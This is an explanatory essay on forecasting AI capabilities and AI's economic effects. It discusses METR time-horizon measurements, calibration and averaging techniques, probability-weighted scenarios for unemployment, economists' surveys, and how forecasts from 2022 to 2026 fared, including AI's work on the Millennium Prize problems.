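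The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it." Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR's tests had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

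By May 2026, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Nearly all of Cotra's range was above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. A forecaster who asks about a measure should therefore also ask whether it will still work at the predicted value.

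### When the line bends or measures the wrong thing

A forecaster who extends a straight line on a log scale assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

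The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon would shift a predicted date by about five months.

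The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. By one reconstruction, which converts scores on other tests into time horizons, the best model in September 2026 could do 27-hour tasks with 80% success. Its 50% horizon would be longer, so Cotra's median was probably too low. But Naam calculates that the 80% horizon for real research work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. His comparison mixes different models and kinds of task, but the gap is large enough that forecasters shouldn't rely on METR's trend alone to predict when bookkeepers will lose their jobs.

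Finally, the cause of a trend can change. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a line fitted to earlier years will be too flat. In April 2026 AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August it had added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

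### Setting a range

Ranges are usually too narrow. In studies of general knowledge, people's 90% intervals typically contain the right answer less than half the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Professionals make the same mistake in their own field. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of stock market returns from American financial executives, whose 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Expertise may not help much. Craig McKenzie and colleagues found in 2008 that experts' best guesses were closer to the truth than novices', but their intervals were also narrower, so they missed about as often.

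One way to avoid just adding a little on either side of a favourite number is to set the ends of the range before the middle. For the time horizon, a forecaster would first choose a low figure with a 10% chance that the truth is below it, and think of what could cause such a result, such as a shortage of chips. Then she would choose a high figure with a 10% chance that the truth is above it, and think of what could cause that, such as AI speeding up its own development. She would choose the median last.

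The evidence for thinking about each end separately is clearer than the evidence for the order. Soll and Klayman's participants gave better intervals when they answered separate questions about the low and high ends than when they gave a range in one go, and better still when they also gave a middle estimate. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge got better results in 2010 by dividing all the possible values into bins and asking people for the probability of each. The intervals implied by their answers contained the truth much more often, though still less than 90% of the time.

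### Arguing the opposite case

Once forecasters have a number, they can test it by arguing against it. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to write down reasons for and against their answers to quiz questions. Writing reasons against an answer made people's confidence more realistic, while writing reasons for it made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of them.

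Arguing the opposite case can also show that a forecast is too cautious. The Good Judgment Project participant recalls that several teammates gave a 75% chance that the UN would register more than 250,000 Syrian refugees by 1 April 2013. The total was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day and passed that mark six months early. Their forecast left a 25% chance that the total wouldn't pass the mark in time, and they would have struggled to explain how that could happen. Cotra did something similar in March when she asked whether AI could really still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

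Forecasters can also make a second estimate by assuming the first is wrong. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to do this, think of reasons why, and answer again. The average of the two answers was more accurate than the first, though averaging with another person's answer helped more. A few strong objections are probably enough, since Tetlock's experts became less accurate when they imagined too many alternative futures.

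### Testing the number with a bet

People can say "20%" without feeling what it means. To check, a member of the college's staff could imagine two prizes of $1,000, both payable in early 2036. She wins one if the number of bookkeepers has halved, and the other if she draws a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 black ones. If she would rather bet on the bookkeepers, her real probability is above 20%. She can then add red balls until she has no preference.

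The test works for ranges too. Someone who gives an 80% interval should be equally happy to bet that it contains the true value or to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 80 red balls in 100. Douglas Hubbard, who trains people to make estimates, finds that most prefer the urn, which suggests that their intervals are too narrow.

But people may also prefer the urn because they dislike unknown odds, so it helps to test bets both for and against the event. Suppose she is indifferent at 20 red balls when she bets that the number of bookkeepers will halve, and at 65 when she bets that it won't. The two numbers should add up to 100, and the missing 15 probably reflect that dislike. Her real probability is then between 20% and 35%. Money can also be worth more in one future than in the other. A bookkeeper who expects to be out of work if the event happens might value the $1,000 more in that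 case, and so seem to think the event more likely than she does. There seems to be little direct evidence that the bet test makes forecasts more accurate, but it takes only a minute.

### Checking that related answers agree

An event can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. People rarely break this rule when they see both questions together, but they are more likely to ignore the deadline when they see only one. In an example from Slate Star Codex, one group of poor forecasters gives a 15% chance of a Korean war in the next five years, and a similar group gives the same 15% for the next fifteen. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance over five years would mean 39% over fifteen. Superforecasters made this mistake much less often.

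AI forecasters have the same problem, because they usually answer each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues took questions from a forecasting benchmark and generated related ones, such as the opposite of each event, a full set of alternatives, and stricter or looser versions. They had a version of GPT-5.1 answer them all, then trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers after reading the reasoning behind each.

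| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reconciling the answers using the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event | −6.6% |
| Adjusting the numbers until they fit the rules | −2.8% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them without special training | +4.0% |

Adjusting the numbers removed every contradiction but barely improved accuracy. A contradiction is more useful as a sign that one of the answers rests on bad reasoning. If the college's staff give an 18% chance that the number of bookkeepers halves by 2030 and a 20% chance that it halves by 2035, their answers are consistent, but they should explain why they see only a 2% chance of it happening between those dates.

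Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and most of the studies that Mellers and colleagues review found only a weak link between consistency and accuracy. But consistency can help decide whose forecasts to trust. In several studies, researchers tested people's logical consistency before they made forecasts, then gave more weight to the forecasts of those who did well. The resulting averages were sometimes over 30% more accurate than simple averages.

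### Averaging several people

Suppose three people independently give the bookkeeping question 10%, 20% and 45%. Their average is 25%. If the event happens, their Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.30, or 0.584 on average, while the 25% forecast will score 0.5625. If it doesn't happen, the 25% forecast will beat their average score by the same amount. Under the Brier score, this gain always equals the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree. The average may still do worse than the best of the three, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. People should write down their numbers before they talk, or the first speaker may influence everyone else.

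After averaging forecasts, researchers at the Good Judgment Project pushed the result away from 50%, a step forecasters call extremizing. One formula turns an average *p* into *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*). With *a* = 2, 70% becomes 84%.

Extremizing can help because each person may know something the others don't. Suppose three people would each say 50% with no information, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, or 93%. But if all three people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%. So extremizing makes sense for people with different information, and much less sense for a team that has already shared what it knows.

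Pushing an average forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and three people with different evidence each raise their forecast to 30%. Combining their evidence gives 86%, because each piece separately raises the probability. The formula would instead lower their 30% average to 16%. The average should move away from the base rate, which is often not 50%.

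The case for extremizing AI forecasts is fairly weak because many forecasters read the same blogs and extend the same METR trend, so five forecasts may contain little more information than one.

### What training and teamwork added

The Good Judgment Project tested whether people could learn to do this better. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training, which covered base rates, averaging and common biases, improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of the four years. A 10% improvement, such as from 0.20 to 0.18, is about the same as giving 58% instead of 55% to everything that happens, which is modest but remarkable for an hour's work. The course taught many things at once, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped. Forecasters who mentioned comparison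 classes in their explanations tended to be more accurate, though they may just have been more careful.

Teamwork helped more. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year, teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project then put the best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams, where they improved further. Mellers and colleagues note that these teams shared more information than ordinary ones and studied their successes and failures more closely. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status the next year, so they were not just lucky. They also beat American intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions, though critics think part of this gap came from how the researchers combined each side's forecasts.

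These gains may not carry over to questions about AI in 2035. Most of the project's questions closed within months, so people could learn from their mistakes. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. Long-range forecasting is easier on some subjects, such as which countries will get nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than other forecasters on that question. But AI is changing faster than nuclear weapons spread. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that superforecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts have. Their habit of favouring the status quo helped them forecast wars and elections, but it may have made their AI forecasts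 worse.

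## How can scenarios be given probabilities and compared?

To work out how likely mass unemployment is, a government needs estimates of how likely each AI scenario is and how likely mass unemployment would be in each one. A story about rapid AI progress isn't enough on its own. Here is an invented forecast of whether American unemployment will pass 10% by the end of 2035.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance of this scenario | Chance that unemployment passes 10% in it | The two multiplied |
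|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 8% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.6% |

The overall chance is 12.6%. Someone who considered only the most likely scenario would say 8%. Rapid progress has a one-in-five chance but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. A forecaster's estimates are consistent only if the overall chance lies between the lowest and highest figures in the third column, so anyone who accepts those figures but puts the overall chance at 50% has made a mistake.

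### Making the scenarios fit together

This sum works only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen. The UK government's five scenarios for 2030 overlap, so it would have to redraw them before using the sum. One way to prevent overlaps is to set thresholds on a single measure. Another is to ask a panel which scenario fits best, as LEAP did in its three-scenario question.

The scenarios also have to cover every possible future, which usually requires an "other" scenario. This might include a war that stops the production of advanced chips. If "other" gets 5%, the three named scenarios share the remaining 95% and contribute 0.95 × 12.6%, or 12.0%, to the probability of high unemployment. If high unemployment has a 20% chance under "other", that adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 13.0%.

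Forecasters can work out how much something they haven't imagined could matter, even if they can't estimate its effects. If the chance in the "other" box could be anything from 0 to 100%, the total is still between 12% and 17%. The size of the box is harder to judge. According to support theory, people will probably make it too small, because the word "other" brings few examples to mind.

### The same total for different reasons

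Suppose Maya made the forecast above, and Omar and Ruth both think she is too optimistic.

| | Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Chance of high unemployment in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30%, 50%, 20% | 2%, 8%, 40% | 12.6% |
| Omar | 20%, 40%, 40% | 2%, 8%, 40% | 19.6% |
| Ruth | 30%, 50%, 20% | 2%, 8%, 75% | 19.6% |

Omar expects faster AI progress than Maya does. Ruth expects the same pace as Maya but thinks rapid progress would put many more people out of work. Omar and Ruth give the same overall probability of high unemployment, so a survey that asked only for that number would miss their disagreement. If AI progress turned out to be rapid, Omar would put the chance of high unemployment at 40% and Ruth at 75%.

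Maya needs different evidence to settle each argument. New results from tests of AI models could narrow her disagreement with Omar, but they would do little to resolve her disagreement with Ruth, which is about how employers and workers respond to new technology.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both sets of numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it, and two of the economists came from the list of famous economists. The researchers gave some economists' answers more weight so that the group matched the invited economists in experience and region.

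The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were much like LEAP's, but this time participants gave them probabilities that added up to 100%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but employers might be slow to use it.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public 18%. These are the economists' median forecasts for the American economy.

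| | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The economists expected substantial progress in AI but hardly any change in growth, which was about 2.4% a year when they answered. Weighting their scenarios accounts for part of this. For 2030, their median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives

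0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%.

Averaging medians is only approximate, but the result matches the economists' overall forecast, so their forecasts were consistent. Surprisingly, they expected little growth even from rapid progress. In their written explanations, they pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

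Most of these economists would probably find Maya's 40% far too high, since their median for unemployment with rapid progress was 6%. But the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. The economists expected rapid progress to push many people out of the labour force, so Maya's question could leave out much of the damage. The AI specialists expected bigger changes by 2050 if progress is rapid, with growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 8%.

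The medians also leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, and got roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force.

### What experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth disagree mainly about the AI, as Maya and Omar do, and not about the economics. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about the economics, as Maya and Ruth do.

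To test this, they imagined picking a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. They calculated how much each of these three picks contributed to the variance of the growth rate.

| Source of the spread in forecasts of growth in 2030 | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
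| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Individual economists' own uncertainty accounts for most of the spread. Disagreement about AI's effects contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about its speed. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If one economist says 6.7% and another says 20%, and both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of the economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

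This method could count some disagreements about AI as disagreements about economics. The researchers had to combine slow and moderate progress in the calculation, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement about AI's economic effects. That probably matters little, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 percentage points. A more serious problem is that "rapid" covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that goes far beyond it, so two economists might forecast different growth rates because they imagined different AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, since most participants who departed from the description imagined better software and worse robots.

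It would be an overreach to apply the result to everyone who argues about AI.

The survey included few people who expect AI to multiply economic growth, and their disagreement with these economists may well be about how capable AI will become.

### Weights from a statistical forecast

The participants in that survey chose their own weights. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), by four economists and statisticians from the International Monetary Fund, the Federal Reserve, Johns Hopkins and Duke University, introduced a way to calculate them instead. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) explains why central banks might want this method. Central bank staff write scenarios, such as a credit crisis, without saying how likely they are. They also produce statistical forecasts that give a probability for every growth rate but don't explain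 what might cause it.

In an invented example, the main forecast gives a 10% chance of recession, a credit-crisis scenario gives 90%, and a statistical forecast gives 20%. The only weights that reproduce the 20% are 87.5% for the main forecast and 12.5% for the crisis scenario (0.875 × 10% + 0.125 × 90% = 20%).

With whole distributions, an exact match is rarely possible, so Adrian and colleagues look for the closest one. Suppose someone sees a growth rate that came from either the weighted scenarios or the statistical forecast, and guesses which, in proportion to how probable each made it. If *f* is the weighted mixture and *p* is the statistical forecast, this person's error rate is

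∫ *f*(*y*)*p*(*y*) / (*f*(*y*) + *p*(*y*)) d*y*.

The error rate is highest, at 50%, when the two distributions are identical. The method therefore chooses the weights that make this rate as high as possible, with a small adjustment that keeps every weight above zero.

The researchers tried this on the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, the month in which a severe recession began. They used two forecasts made at the time, converted to the same measure of growth. The New York Fed's forecast gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink, and a survey of professional forecasters gave 7%.

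| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight from the New York Fed's forecast | Weight from the professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Two others | 1.2% and 1.6% | 4% | 4% |

The repeated figures arise because the researchers did not let any scenario outweigh the main forecast. Even with the best weights, the scenarios matched the New York Fed's forecast poorly, because none was severe enough. Staff who saw this gap in 2007 would have had a reason to write a more severe scenario. Adrian and colleagues also suggest adding a deliberately wide "backstop" scenario, which works like an "other" box.

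These weights are probabilities only if every scenario and the statistical forecast come from the same model, and the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible outcome, which is usually not the case. The housing scenario got 1% because its growth rate was so close to the main forecast's that including it barely improved the match, not because a housing slump was unlikely.

The weights also can't be better than the statistical forecast. Central banks have decades of data on growth, but nobody has a comparable record of economies with highly capable AI. A pooled survey of economists could replace the forecast, but the weights would then mostly reflect what the economists already believed.

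### Which early events would change the estimate?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to name early events that would greatly change their estimate of a later outcome. People who have given their scenarios probabilities can then watch for these events. A conditional tree starts with today's probability, branches on whether an early event happens, and gives a new probability at the end of each branch.

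Here are two possible branches for Maya, who starts at 12.6%.

| Early event | Chance of the event | Chance of high unemployment if it happens | If it does not | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most large employers stop hiring beginners for office jobs | 30% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| A fifth of office workers lose their jobs in one year | 1% | 80% | 11.9% | 3% |

Mass job losses would shock Maya far more, but she hardly expects them, so she would learn almost nothing from finding out that they had not happened. The hiring question is more informative because either answer would change her mind.

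The last column uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% and 100%. Maya's 12.6% has an entropy of 0.546. Her expected entropy after she learns the answer about hiring is 0.3 times the entropy of 28% plus 0.7 times the entropy of 6%, or 0.486, which is 11% lower.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative some of these were. Among questions that close by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. By the superforecasters' estimates, learning the outcome of a famous bet on whether a computer will pass a version of the Turing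 test by 2029 would remove only 0.27% of their uncertainty.

Even the best question removed only about 6%, and one person could change the rankings. The highest-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It ranked first largely because one superforecaster, who gave this a 0.5% chance, would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Nobody will know before 2030 whether people change their minds as much as they predicted.

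Seven of the superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions about warning signs. Exactly one combination will happen, so the researchers could add up the results as in Maya's table. The implied chance of extinction was 0.94% on average. It would rise about elevenfold if all four warning signs appeared and fall by about 70% if none did. The same people had averaged 0.25% in the main survey months earlier. Most of the increase came from two of them, who had raised their estimates about fourfold. Events in between might explain this, but so might the exercise itself, since Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities after imagining more futures.

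A shared tree may not suit people who disagree deeply. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that they often see the world differently, so an event that is important to one person's reasoning may not appear in another's.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

Better AI might cause both a hiring freeze and high unemployment, so Maya's tree doesn't show that the freeze would cause the unemployment. If better AI is behind both, forcing companies to hire beginners would not help much. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives an example from politics. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help them win and might then continue.

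An invented example shows how large this effect can be. In it, the economy is equally likely to be good or bad in 2026, and the election doesn't affect it.

| Economy in 2026 | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose. The gap disappears when we compare only the cases in which the 2026 economy was bad, because the chance is then 70% whoever wins. A voter who saw only the first two figures could easily blame the party for the 20-point difference.

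Warnings about AI raise the same problem. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems took away many people's basic freedoms by 2030. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, pointed out that such an event might be a sign of dangerous AI but also reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another study, a largely overlapping group had said warning events with many deaths would make them *less* worried about extinction, mostly for Aldred's reason.

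Karger and colleagues compare their slow and rapid scenarios and estimate that rapid AI progress would remove about 10 million people from the American labour force by 2050. But they note that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so AI might not cause the whole gap between the scenarios.

### Can AI systems make these forecasts?

AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition meant. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026, who were preparing a new test, expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent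 person.

AI may eventually have an advantage on causal questions, because a forecaster can approximate a causal answer by combining many conditional ones. In the election example, separating good and bad economies was enough. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but not for a machine. The answer would still be wrong if the list omitted an important factor. At least one company is already trying something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

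Such a study is difficult because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what the change causes.

### Should scenarios have weights at all?

Many scenario planners prefer not to assign probabilities. They fear that people will prepare for the most likely scenario and ignore the others, which would defeat the purpose of writing several. The experiments on belief digitization give this fear some support. Probabilities can also look more exact than they are. Adrian and colleagues report that in April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios without probabilities, because American trade policy was too uncertain for a single forecast.

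When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own, treating every scenario as equally likely or fixing on the most vivid. A probability can also be the best argument for taking an unlikely scenario seriously. Suppose a retraining scheme costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion, but only if AI progress is rapid. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the scheme saves $2 billion on average, so it is worth funding even though it will probably prove unnecessary. An official who knows only that rapid progress is "plausible" can't make that calculation.

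Scenarios don't need probabilities when an exercise is meant to find weak points. Bank regulators, for example, test whether banks could survive a severe recession, and they can learn which banks would fail without knowing how likely the recession is. A government needs probabilities only when it decides how much to spend on fixing each weakness.

Officials who distrust exact weights can use a range. If Maya is unsure whether rapid progress has a 10% or a 30% chance, and keeps the ratio between the chances of slow and moderate progress fixed, her total ranges from 9% to 16%.

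## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Most people who forecast AI's abilities between 2022 and 2026 underestimated how fast they would improve, including superforecasters, AI researchers and the public. Leaders of AI companies more often overestimated it. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on jobs and economic growth have been accurate so far, although most of the important ones are about dates that haven't arrived yet.

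### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that closed first. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI systems.

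| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

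The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general.

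Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, unlike AI test scores.

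### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, and he expected more progress than most people did on the first two measures below.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
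| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also forecast that AI would have a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and he thought this was on track. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts the two about test scores as misses, since both were far too low.

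The rest of the panel made worse forecasts about FrontierMath. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems by the end of 2030.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts look slightly better in LEAP's own figures than in Todd's account. Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that it got there in April. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, which had passed only the public's median. But more than seven months of 2026 remained.

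Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. LEAP's first three surveys support his claim about the public, who expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. Superforecasters differed less from experts, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts, more in 4%, and about the same in the rest. By spring 2026, they sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. If the reconstruction that Ramez Naam cites is right, AI had passed that mark by September 2026, so all three forecasts were too late.

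### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave an earlier median of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question required an AI system to work alone and publish in a journal.

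In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a looser question that also counted substantial help from AI. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Panellists who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians could solve one of the problems within a year to 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. One panellist with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

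Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year, according to Alexander.

On 1 September 2026, after rumours that two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI released a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. It also released a version of the proof that a computer can check. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't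 expect it to solve any."

Hassabis's forecast was about two months too early and wrong about the company. By early December, AI had helped solve several of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using AI tools on closely related problems for nearly a year. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute is about who deserves credit for the ideas. It has little bearing on LEAP's question, which requires only that mathematicians judge AI's contribution original, important and probably impossible without AI.

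LEAP's forecasts for 2027 may still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that he took "solved" to mean accepted by the Clay Institute. Under its two-year rule, the institute can't accept a proof from September 2026 before September 2028. Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027, almost entirely because of this rule, and 40% by 2030, twice the median. If LEAP settles the question his way, the experts' 10% for 2027 will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, whereas the same forecast would have scored 0.81 if the question had been about the proof itself.

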